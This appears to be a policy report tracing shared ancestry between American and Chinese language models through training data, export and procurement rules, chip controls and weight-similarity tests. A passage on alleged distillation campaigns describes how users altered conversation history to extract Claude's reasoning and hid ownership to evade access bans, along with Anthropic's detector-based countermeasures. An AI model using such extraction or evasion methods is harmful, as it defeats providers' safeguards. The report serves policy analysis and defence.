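The team had first tried removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, but models trained on what remained hardly improved. In a 2013 snapshot, the text the team removed was better than the text it kept, which contained more advertising and keyword lists. Good pages apparently stay online for years and reappear in successive snapshots. Two developers who download different snapshots may therefore collect many of the same good pages.

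NVIDIA built another large public set, Nemotron-CC, from 99 snapshots. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) report that it has 4.4 trillion tokens of original English text and 1.9 trillion that a language model reworded. They wanted a larger set because two popular alternatives, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu (the educational part of FineWeb), discard about 90% of the text. NVIDIA scored each page with three quality classifiers and used the highest score, so a page could rate well with a high score from only one of them.

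Finally, a developer mixes the filtered web text with code, books and other material, and decides how often the model will see each source.

### What developers disclose

Meta disclosed the most about its training data with its first LLaMA models. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists seven sources for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. English pages from five Common Crawl snapshots made up 67% of the mixture, and C4, a public dataset filtered from a 2019 snapshot, made up 15%. Wikipedia, books and GitHub code made up 4.5% each, scientific papers 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. The Wikipedia articles were in 20 languages, none of them Chinese. LLaMA-13B, the base of ChatBIT, was trained on a trillion tokens in the same proportions, so the Beijing team adapted a model trained on very little Chinese.

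Meta disclosed less about its training data with each generation of Llama. Its report on Llama 2 gives language shares, about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, but doesn't list sources. For Llama 3, Meta gave only the shares of four broad categories, such as code and general knowledge.

DeepSeek also disclosed less over time. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) describes a dataset of 2 trillion tokens, mainly Chinese and English. DeepSeek removed duplicates across 91 Common Crawl snapshots together, which eliminated four times as many documents as removing them within a single snapshot. At least one Chinese developer whose models the PLA wants therefore started with the same web archive as Meta. For DeepSeek-V2, later in 2024, the company reported 8.1 trillion tokens, with about 12% more Chinese than English. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a total of more than 32 trillion tokens and lists a few categories, such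 as web pages, mathematics, code and long documents, but doesn't name sources or give language shares.

Alibaba's report on Qwen3 doesn't name the web sources in the training data. It gives a total of 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and says that Alibaba used its own models to read text from PDF files and to write synthetic textbooks, questions and code.

NVIDIA is the exception among current developers. Its page for Nemotron 3 Super lists 153 datasets, including 3.36 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl, 813 billion in other languages and 747 billion of code from GitHub (NVIDIA, 2026). The datasets total about 15.6 trillion tokens, but the model trained on 25 trillion, so its training must have repeated some text.

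| Model | Tokens | Sources | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 1.4 trillion | Seven, with shares | English web pages, Wikipedia in 20 languages |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion | Not listed | 90% English, 0.13% Chinese |
| DeepSeek LLM (2024) | 2 trillion | Common Crawl named, no shares | Mainly Chinese and English |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 8.1 trillion | Not listed | 12% more Chinese than English |
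| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | Categories only | 119, no shares |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | More than 32 trillion | Categories only | Not stated |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 25 trillion | 153 datasets, many with sizes | English and 19 others |

These token counts are only roughly comparable because each developer's tokeniser splits text differently. A tokeniser designed for English can cut a Chinese sentence into far more pieces than one designed for Chinese.

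### One crawl, two corpora

Common Crawl appears in the records of Meta, DeepSeek and NVIDIA, but developers who draw on the same source can still build different corpora. Suppose two developers start with the same 1,000 pages and each keeps 100. If their filters are independent, the second developer will keep one in ten of the first developer's pages, just as it keeps one in ten of all pages. They then share 10 pages, which is 10% of each corpus but only about 5% of the 190 different pages in the two corpora combined.

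If the filters instead agree on 80 of their 100 picks, the two corpora together contain 120 different pages and the shared part is 67%. For two corpora of equal size that share a fraction a of their pages, the shared part of the combined set is

J = a / (2 − a)

Su and colleagues measured how often two real filters, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, chose the same documents from one 2021 Common Crawl snapshot. FineWeb-Edu looks for educational value, while DCLM looks for text that resembles good answers to questions. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1% were rated that way by both. DCLM chose about 22% of the documents that FineWeb-Edu chose. It kept about 11% of the text in a larger test, so the overlap was roughly twice what chance would predict.

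Even the choice of extraction program affects which pages end up in a training set. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same pages through the three programs behind FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC and applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived filtering, 61% did so with only one of the three programs. One program might drop a table or leave in a menu, which changes the page's quality score. Models trained on the three versions nevertheless did about equally well on standard tests of language understanding, so similar scores are poor evidence that two models learned from the same pages.

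The overlap also depends on how much of the web each developer keeps. If two unrelated filters each keep half of a crawl, half the pages in each filtered set also appear in the other, and the shared part rises to 33% of the combined set. Corpora have grown from LLaMA's 1.4 trillion tokens to more than 30 trillion, and developers can hardly reach that size if they discard nine-tenths of the web. For this reason alone, American and Chinese corpora probably share more pages than they used to, although some of the growth is synthetic text.

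### Chinese text, Chinese rules and private material

American and Chinese corpora differ most obviously in language. Chinese-language pages make up about 5% of a typical Common Crawl snapshot, and English pages more than 40%. A developer who wants as much Chinese as English, as DeepSeek did in 2024, must either discard most of the English or find Chinese text elsewhere. Much Chinese writing is in apps such as WeChat that foreign crawlers barely reach, so a Chinese company's own collection probably contains a lot of text that no American model was trained on.

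NVIDIA took Chinese text from only three snapshots, and used simpler filters because it had no reliable quality classifiers for languages other than English. Its Chinese web data is therefore likely smaller and of lower quality than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's.

China also regulates training data directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how companies must check their data. Before collecting text from a source, a company must assess the source and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes inciting subversion of state power. After collection, staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must pass.

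If applied strictly, these rules would exclude many foreign news sites and forums that an American developer would keep. But the standard permits foreign sources if a company combines them sensibly with domestic ones, so the rules don't prevent Chinese developers from training models on English web text. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China, not models that an organisation develops for its own use, so a PLA unit could pretrain a model without following them. However, the units in the procurement records mostly want models from companies that also serve the public.

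DeepSeek wrote in its V2 report that it had filtered contentious content tied to the values of particular regions out of the model's training data. It suggested this as a reason the model lagged on a set of moral questions that it considered mainly American. American and Chinese corpora are most likely to differ in their web text about politics and values, which probably matters more to an intelligence analyst than web text about chemistry.

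Licensed text also makes corpora differ, because a publisher can sell it to one company and not another. NVIDIA lists private collections from other organisations, including a database of regulations from around the world and a store of professional translations. Classified documents differ even more between governments, but they seldom belong in a base model's corpus. A government is more likely to use them in fine-tuning, as NORINCO's research academy proposed with intercepted signals, or to give them to a finished model as reference material. In both cases, the model has already trained on trillions of tokens of public text.

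### English, code and shared tools

English may still be the largest shared element. DeepSeek-V2's corpus had 12% more Chinese than English, so it could have contained up to 3.8 trillion English tokens, more than twice as many as LLaMA's whole corpus. The V2 report doesn't give the exact figure, which would be lower if other languages and code made up much of the total.

American and Chinese training data probably overlap more in code than in ordinary web text. Programmers everywhere use the same languages and publish much of their work on GitHub, and model developers in both countries want more code because it improves their models' coding ability. Wikipedia is much smaller but easy to download in full, and developers tend to train on it more than once. Meta trained LLaMA on its Wikipedia articles about two and a half times, compared with roughly once for web pages.

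Public sets of filtered web text could increase the overlap, since anyone can download FineWeb or Nemotron-CC and skip most of the work of preparing such text. NVIDIA lists a multilingual version of FineWeb among its sources. DeepSeek and Alibaba don't say whether they use such sets. If a Chinese developer used FineWeb-Edu, its training data would also depend on an American model, because Hugging Face selected the set's pages with a classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of educational value. NVIDIA left the classifier out of its pipeline because of the licence.

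Even developers who write their own filters look for similar pages. Researchers usually call a page high quality when a classifier predicts it will be useful for pretraining, and *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) notes that this is only a proxy for benchmark scores. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both report results on MMLU and several other well-known American tests, so they have the same reason to favour pages full of the facts and explanations that help models score well on these tests.

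Some American and Chinese models also share a vocabulary. Meta made Llama 3's tokeniser by extending the list of about 100,000 token merges that OpenAI had published for GPT-3.5, according to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). Alibaba started from the same OpenAI vocabulary for the first Qwen models and added Chinese characters and words. The two families therefore split much English text in nearly the same way, but sharing a tokeniser does not transfer any learned weights.

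Translation also brings some Chinese pages into American corpora. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA used Qwen to translate web pages from nine languages, including Chinese, and kept those that its classifiers scored highly. NVIDIA lists the translated text at about 390 billion tokens. The company later found that the classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative pages, such as advertisements, so it filtered the set again for the public release and removed about 10.6% of the tokens.

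### When a model calls itself ChatGPT

AI-written text is now common in training data too. DeepSeek says it unintentionally trained V3's base model on OpenAI answers contained in ordinary web pages.

Web text can teach a model the wrong name for itself, because a base model has no separate record of who made it. Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 passages in which a chatbot states its name, and the name is ChatGPT in 900 of them. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards these frequencies, so when someone asks the base model what it is, it will give "ChatGPT" a probability of about 90%. After fine-tuning, a question that is unusual or in a rarely used language can still lead the model to call itself ChatGPT.

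The wrong name is therefore not enough to tell whether a developer queried OpenAI's model or only crawled the web. DeepSeek's account serves the company's interests, and outsiders can't check it without the corpus, but it is plausible because Meta's Llama 3.1 base model gave similar false answers.

Dates can sometimes rule out the presence of ChatGPT's answers in a model's training text. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. LLaMA's web pages date from 2017 to 2020 and its Wikipedia articles from mid-2022, so neither source could have included those answers. Dates cannot rule them out for newer corpora. NVIDIA's web snapshots run well into 2025, and the company also lists a public collection of a million chatbot conversations among its sources.

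Developers have begun to filter machine-written pages. For V4, DeepSeek removed web content that looked mass-produced or followed a template, to avoid model collapse, in which models trained on other models' text gradually lose variety. The filter should catch a site with thousands of generated articles, but it would probably miss a single ChatGPT answer pasted into a forum. DeepSeek also built V4's corpus on top of V3's, so some of the OpenAI answers that V3 learned from may still be in it. People now post answers from DeepSeek and Qwen online too, where American crawlers can collect them.

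### Why the overlap is so hard to measure

Researchers can measure overlap directly only when both corpora are public. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) measured it for public web collections in three languages. Removing near-duplicates from the combined collections shrank the total by 41% for Arabic, 45% for Turkish and 42% for Hindi. They treat agreement between collections as a sign that independent teams valued the same page. But not all the teams were independent, because the makers of CulturaX built it partly from the multilingual version of C4, another of the collections. In a specialised Arabic collection, 94% of the documents survived the removal of duplicates, so a team can draw on the same web and still produce a distinctive collection.

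Alrashed and Orabona did not test English or Chinese, and no comparable figure exists for DeepSeek's corpus against Meta's or NVIDIA's. Even a detailed description of a corpus is not enough to reconstruct it. *RedPajama* (2024) tried to recreate LLaMA's training text from Meta's published recipe. It scored each page with its own version of Meta's quality filter and discarded pages below 0.25 because that left about as much text as Meta had reported, but two corpora of the same size can still contain different pages.

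Some researchers look for traces of the training corpus in the released model. A tokeniser's vocabulary is built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of tokens in a sample of text, so the order of the merges contains clues about the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* used these clues to estimate that LLaMA's tokeniser sample was 23% books and 11% web pages, whereas Meta had reported 4.5% books and 82% web text for the model's training data. The researchers suspect that Meta trained the tokeniser on a different mixture. A model's answers also contain clues. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that models trained on identical data gave similar predictions without sharing weights, but this similarity can't be used to calculate how many pages the models have in common.

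A single percentage would also be misleading when one corpus is much larger than the other. If DeepSeek V4's 32 trillion tokens had included all 1.4 trillion of LLaMA's, the overlap would be 100% of LLaMA's text but only about 4% of V4's. Counting shared pages misses overlap when two corpora contain the same news agency report from different websites, or the same facts in different words.

Shared web text is the widest connection between American and Chinese models because nearly every developer of a large base model uses the public web, which requires no licence, account or contact with other developers. It is also the hardest connection to measure because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, OpenAI and xAI all keep their corpora private. Measuring how much text Gemini and Qwen share, for example, would require both Google's and Alibaba's corpora.

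## Laws, access bans and chips that separate American and Chinese AI

The barriers set by Washington, Beijing and AI companies mostly concern finished models, and few apply the same rules to a model's weights and its outputs. No American or allied ban on Chinese AI stops American and Chinese developers from training on the same web pages. The table lists the main barriers as of late 2026.

| Barrier | Shared weights | Shared outputs | Status |
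|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, US defence act for 2026 | Keeps DeepSeek's models out of Pentagon work | Unclear | In force |
| Section 1651, Senate defence bill for 2027 | Would keep out ten Chinese developers' models and their derivatives | Would cover substantial distillation | Not law by mid-October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies | Unclear | Introduced in October |
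| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | No effect | Aims to stop distillation of American models | Not law by mid-November |
| American companies' refusal to serve China | Keeps closed weights on American-controlled servers | Reduces distillation | In force |
| US chip export controls | No direct effect | No direct effect | In force, partly relaxed |
| China's pressure to buy domestic technology | Favours Chinese weights | Little effect | In force |
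| China's draft export controls | Would restrict some future transfers abroad | No effect | Consultation closed on 15 November |

### The Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, part of the annual series of laws that set American defence policy, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the term means any AI, or "successor" AI, from DeepSeek or from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. It also includes AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use any of this AI on Pentagon contracts, but the section does not restrict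 its use in their other business.

For other Chinese developers, the section requires much less. The secretary only had to consider issuing guidance against models that pose a security risk and come from companies based in China, under Chinese control or on certain US government lists. Contractors must stop using those models only if the secretary issues it. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, treats models from all these companies as covered, but the statute defines "covered artificial intelligence" and "covered artificial intelligence company" separately. Under the statute's plain wording, an engineer who wrote Pentagon code with Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi, would not breach the mandatory ban.

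One of those government lists names companies that the Pentagon considers linked to China's armed forces. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to it on 8 June 2026, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a bulletin from a Japanese export-control centre. Alibaba had sued the Defense Department by the end of the month, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen. The listing does not by itself ban Alibaba's Qwen from Pentagon work, and the secretary could probably already act against Alibaba because it is headquartered in China.

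Section 1532 most clearly covers weights that DeepSeek released itself. These include the distilled Llama, because DeepSeek developed the released version, even though Meta pretrained the model. The section probably does not cover Nemotron 3, which NVIDIA developed using DeepSeek's answers as training data. An American company's renamed, fine-tuned copy of a DeepSeek model is harder to classify, and Freshfields expects difficult questions about how far "successor" reaches. The firm also expects that even subcontractors will have to certify compliance and risk lawsuits for false claims. A subcontractor that doesn't know what its software contains could easily certify compliance incorrectly.

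The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, operational military activities or mission-critical functions. Because these grounds are broad, finding a DeepSeek model in a Pentagon laboratory would not prove that anyone had broken the law.

### Bills that would reach a model's descendants

The Senate's version of the next defence act would close much of this gap. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Section 1651 would require the Pentagon to ban models from DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. The ban would also cover "derivative models", which are models substantially derived from the listed ones through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits). According to Zhou's summary, this definition covers outputs used for training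 as well as weights.

That wording could create a problem for NVIDIA. Alibaba's Qwen reworded some of Nemotron 3's pretraining text, and Chinese models wrote many of its fine-tuning examples. The Pentagon's lawyers would have to decide whether that makes Nemotron "substantially" derived from Qwen. A strict reading would exclude a model family made by one of the eight companies that agreed to supply the classified networks. It would also penalise NVIDIA for disclosing which models generated its training data, since nobody could apply the same test to a closed model whose developer hadn't disclosed this.

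A list of names also leaves gaps. StepFun, one of the six companies that American agencies accuse of distillation, is not among the ten.

Section 1651 is not law. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence act, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Several other bills are further behind. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would stop all federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, so it would probably cover Composer 2. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

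The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is the bill aimed most directly at outputs. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Hansen also wants the government to add Chinese companies involved in distillation to the Entity List. Zhipu is already on that list, but by mid-October the government had added none of the others in response to the distillation accusations.

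None of these measures would stop an ordinary American company from downloading Qwen. The White House has agreed to a voluntary framework under which American developers submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, and that officials were separately negotiating limits on Chinese models.

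Allied bans have mostly concerned DeepSeek's apps and online services. Taiwan told its public agencies to stop using DeepSeek at the start of February 2025, and Australia ordered DeepSeek products off government systems days later. South Korea's defence ministry blocked access from its internet-connected computers the same week. These bans protect official data from being sent to China, but blocking a website does not remove a DeepSeek model that a supplier has renamed and built into its software.

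### Closed models and the customers they exclude

American companies control who gets their models' outputs mainly by choosing their customers. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking access to its developer interface from mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already did not sell Claude in China, extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities in China or another unsupported country. A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary can no longer buy access to Claude legitimately, though it can still try to hide its ownership.

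The alleged campaigns against Claude show how easily such bans can be evaded. In October 2026 Anthropic added technical defences. According to Zhou, users can no longer alter a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, and older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage detector checks for bulk extraction, and Anthropic then cuts suspected distillers' quotas, closes their accounts or charges them for requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% and a fall of 90–99% in the reasoning text that users can extract.

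Even a cut that large may leave enough to be useful. The same reduction would shrink the estimated 29 billion tokens in Alibaba's alleged exchanges to between 290 million and 2.9 billion. By comparison, DeepSeek used 4.3 billion for its distilled Qwen and Llama models, and a distiller who wanted one narrow skill might need far less. Distillers could also switch to another company's model, which is why Anthropic has asked other American providers to adopt similar defences. The measures cost Anthropic revenue and can disrupt honest customers.

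The US government can restrict access to AI models more tightly than a company's own rules do. On 12 June 2026 it suspended all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company said it would have to disable both models for all customers. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

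An order like this can cut off allies as well as rivals, which gives France or South Korea a practical reason to want its own base model. Such an order would not have affected copies of Llama already downloaded in Seoul or Beijing.

### Beijing's controls on foreign and Chinese models

China restricts AI entering the country and, increasingly, AI leaving it. The main foreign chatbots are not legally available to the public there. Its 2023 Interim Measures, which also govern training data, let the internet regulator arrange technical blocks against foreign services that break Chinese rules. Companies have added their own limits. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The ban closes one ordinary route for Claude's outputs to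 enter Alibaba's software, but it would not affect fraudulent accounts of the kind Anthropic alleges.

Procurement rules reinforce the separation. On 22 June China's finance ministry barred government buyers from products made by 46 American companies, which CISTEC describes as defence companies and others. The ban looks more like retaliation for the Pentagon's list than a rule about language models. The broader pressure to buy domestic technology matters more for model lineage, because it favours suppliers who offer Chinese models on Chinese hardware. PLA buyers have named mostly Chinese models since early 2025, although a model with a Chinese name can still use Llama weights.

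In July 2026 Beijing was also considering limits on exports of its own best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported talks between officials and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that officials discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights while still letting overseas customers use the models as a service.

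The draft rules of 16 October are milder for published models. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some large models and agents, and sort exports by whether restricted technology itself leaves China. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry's explanation. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would need a licence. Answering that customer's requests through an online interface or app would not, and neither would providing a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device. Developers who release restricted technology as open source would get licences automatically, and the rules would exempt anything already public.

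Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work. A PLA unit was already unlikely to publish a model fine-tuned on secret documents on Hugging Face, so this part of the draft would mostly put existing practice into law.

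Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports, citing an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week. If the final rules resemble the draft, American developers could still train on Chinese models' answers, but Beijing would have a legal way to withhold a future model's weights.

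### Nvidia and Huawei chips in PLA records

Washington's most ambitious barrier is its controls on chip exports. According to AI Central, the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, tightened the rules in each of the following years and negotiated parallel controls with Japan and the Netherlands. It has since eased some restrictions. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a path to selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the licensing that followed in January. Congress, however, has pushed for tighter controls. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports a July move to add three China-focused export measures to the 2027 defence act.

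PLA records mention both American and Chinese chips. In a report printed by Taipei Times in October 2025, Reuters reviewed two years of patent filings and found 35 applications that cited Nvidia's A100 chip. They came from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with a history of defence research. The same institutions filed 15 AI patents that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. As late as June 2025, the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering reported training a target-detection system on A100s.

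These figures don't show that the institutions broke the export controls. Nvidia sold the A100 in China before Washington banned it, and Reuters could not determine whether the chips came from stocks bought earlier. Patents also lag behind purchases, so a count of 35 to 15 may reflect the chips laboratories used in 2022 better than those they used in 2025. Nvidia dismissed the finding, saying that small quantities of old, second-hand products enable nothing new and that China has enough domestic chips for its military.

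McFaul and Bresnick found requests that are harder to explain with old stock. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory sought H100s, a chip that first shipped at about the time the ban began, so very few can have reached China legally. In July 2025 another buyer asked for a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. A unit had also tried in July 2024 to rent 10 million core-hours of computing from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. If these were ordinary processor cores, the order equals about 1,140 cores running for a year, or roughly ten large servers. That is enough for simulations but tiny compared with the clusters that train leading models.

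McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they cannot say how much the PLA received or uses. Many of the documents they collected require domestic technology. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claim to rely only on Chinese hardware. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips in the notices and patents it reviewed but could not independently confirm Cheung's claim. The PLA most likely uses both American-designed and Chinese hardware, with Huawei's share growing.

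### Why weights can move from one chip to another

AI systems that run on different chips can still descend from the same model. Running a model mostly means multiplying numbers by its weights and adding the results. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips can both do this arithmetic, but they need different software. To move a model from one to the other, engineers rewrite or retune the routines that divide the work across the chip, then load the same weights.

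The new chip may also store numbers in a different format. A common 16-bit format stores a weight of 0.3 as about 0.3008, and a common 8-bit format, which has fewer possible values, stores it as 0.3125. Converting 8-bit weights into this 16-bit format keeps every value exact but doubles the memory they need, while converting the other way rounds them slightly. Chips can also add long lists of numbers in different orders. This changes the last digits of a result and occasionally the model's choice of word, but neither this nor the change of format alters the model's lineage.

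DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia H800 chips and published 8-bit weights in December 2024. On the release page, it already directed users of Huawei's Ascend chips to a 16-bit version. Converting the model to 16-bit increases its size from about 670 gigabytes to 1.3 terabytes. By December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, a newer model, according to TechNode. The statement does not show which chips trained that model.

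In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin writes that the export controls place a real burden on Chinese laboratories, which spend engineering time adapting models to domestic chips. But the PLA could still run weights that Meta first trained in the United States if a supplier put DeepSeek's distilled Llama on a Huawei machine. Even a new base model trained entirely on Huawei chips could have learned from Claude's answers.

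Chip controls may increase overlap. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress, points out that the controls mainly restrict chips for training leading models, while open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI. A developer short of chips therefore has more reason to adapt existing weights or learn from a stronger teacher than to pretrain from scratch. The controls could still serve their purpose of slowing Chinese AI, and McFaul and Bresnick argue that slower commercial laboratories would also mean weaker models for the PLA. But the controls are poorly suited to the separate goal of reducing common ancestry.

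### Can the split end the overlap?

The best argument that laws, access bans and chips can separate American and Chinese military AI is based on the newest systems. American military staff mostly use closed models, whose weights the PLA cannot download, while PLA buyers ask for Chinese models that the Pentagon already bans or may soon have to ban. Both sides run their sensitive work on isolated networks, where a PLA unit cannot query Claude and neither government's fine-tuned models are likely to leak into the other's. Meta has stopped developing Llama, the only model family known to have been used in military projects in both countries. On this view, the documented overlap in weights dates mainly from 2023 and 2024 and will fade as agencies replace old models.

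This argument is strong for shared weights, which new systems probably do share less often than the research projects of 2024 did. It is weaker for everything that happened before the barriers existed, because a ban in 2026 does not remove what a model's parent learned in 2024. Meta cannot recall LLaMA-13B, and Beijing's draft explicitly exempts published models. Developers also reuse their own earlier work, as DeepSeek did when it built V4's corpus on V3's.

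New common ancestors are also still appearing, partly because both governments favour open releases. China gives them automatic licences, while many in Washington want American open-weight models to win users around the world. In October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, and Reflection, another Pentagon supplier, released its first open-weight model, Beam, with 501 billion weights. If the Pentagon adopts Beam or Nemotron while a PLA laboratory experiments with the same files, the two militaries will share weights again, without either having stolen them. Political pressure makes a PLA unit less likely to choose an American model, but the files remain available.

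Isolated networks can also keep models with older lineages in use, because updates reach them slowly. An agency that copied a Llama derivative onto such a network in 2024 could still be running it.

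## How ancestry is detected and what a descendant inherits

If an agency is still running a renamed Llama derivative from 2024, a technician with its weight files could probably identify the parent within minutes. Most models on Hugging Face document no parent, according to Bin Adil and Aamir's paper on the tracing tool modelDNA, so researchers have developed several tests to identify one. Some tests compare weights and others compare answers, and the two approaches can identify different ancestors for the same model.

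### A weight test, step by step

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe a test that needs only two sets of weights, with no questions or training data. A language model is a stack of layers, and most layers contain a block that takes a list of d numbers, expands it into a longer list, shrinks it back to d numbers and adds the result to the original list. One weight matrix, W₁, does the expanding and another, W₂, does the shrinking. The test starts by multiplying them:

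M = W₂W₁

The product of the two matrices, M, is a square table with d rows and d columns. Someone hiding a copied model could easily shuffle the order of the numbers in the longer list, which would scramble both matrices without changing the model's answers. M would stay the same, so the shuffle would not hide the copying.

In trained models, the numbers on the diagonal of M tend to share a common value, even if the models are unrelated. The test removes this shared pattern by subtracting the diagonal's average:

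R = M − (t/d) I

Here t is the sum of the diagonal, and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test then calculates the cosine similarity of R between matching blocks of the two models and averages the results. A score near 1 indicates a common ancestor, and one near 0 indicates independent training.

For example, suppose d is 2 and the original model's M has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 1). An unrelated model's M has the rows (2.5, −1) and (1, 1.5). Their cosine similarity is 0.74, which seems to suggest shared ancestry. Both diagonals average 2, and subtracting 2 from each diagonal entry reduces the similarity to exactly 0. A lightly fine-tuned copy with the rows (3.1, 1.1) and (0.1, 0.9) still scores 0.999 after the same subtraction. The analysis that wrongly linked Upstage's model to Zhipu's in South Korea lacked this kind of correction.

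Thakur and Khoury set the threshold at the highest score that any independently trained model of the same shape reaches against the original. They tried the test on small models of about 30 million weights, with 21 related pairs and 24 unrelated ones:

| How the second model was made | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weights stored with fewer digits | 0.999 |
| Low-rank adaptation | 0.998 |
| Further training of all weights | 0.980 |
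| Pruning of 30–70% of the weights | 0.937 |
| Independent training | 0.003 |
| Distillation into a fresh model | 0.002 |

The lowest score for a descendant was 0.855 and the highest for any other model was 0.004, so the test made no mistakes. It also worked on public models with about 7 billion weights. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995 against the original, and Vicuna scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored only 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same shape scored 0.0004 or less. Four of these were Chinese (two Baichuan models, InternLM and Yi), so the test can distinguish a Chinese model that copies Llama's design from one that starts with Llama's weights.

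The test could also settle which Llama model the ChatBIT team used. Both candidates have the same number of layers and the same width, and Meta pretrained them separately, so ChatBIT should score high against one and close to zero against the other. But the team has not published ChatBIT's weights.

### What weights do not reveal

A distilled student that starts from fresh weights scores no higher on a weight test than an unrelated model, even if it has learned to imitate its teacher. Every weight test has this limit, because none of the student's weights began as copies of the teacher's.

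DeepSeek's small R1 models show how misleading weight tests can be. They are called distilled, but they started from Qwen and Llama weights. *SELF* (2025), another weight test, places two of them at distances of 3.4 and 4.8 from their Qwen parents. In its main comparison, related models were less than 21 apart and unrelated ones more than 34. The test correctly detects Alibaba's contribution but can't detect DeepSeek's. If a PLA laboratory did run the "DeepSeek-70B" it asked for, a weight test would probably identify Meta as the source and miss R1's contribution.

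Comparing models' weights does not reveal whether they were trained on the same text. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) trained four small models, one for each combination of two random starting points and two datasets. Their test linked models with the same starting point even if the training text differed, but they found no link between models trained on the same text from different starting points.

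The same test found no relationship between the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. So the best-known American and Chinese open-weight families appear to have separate weights, at least in these versions, which fits what their developers say. The result doesn't rule out shared training text or distillation between them.

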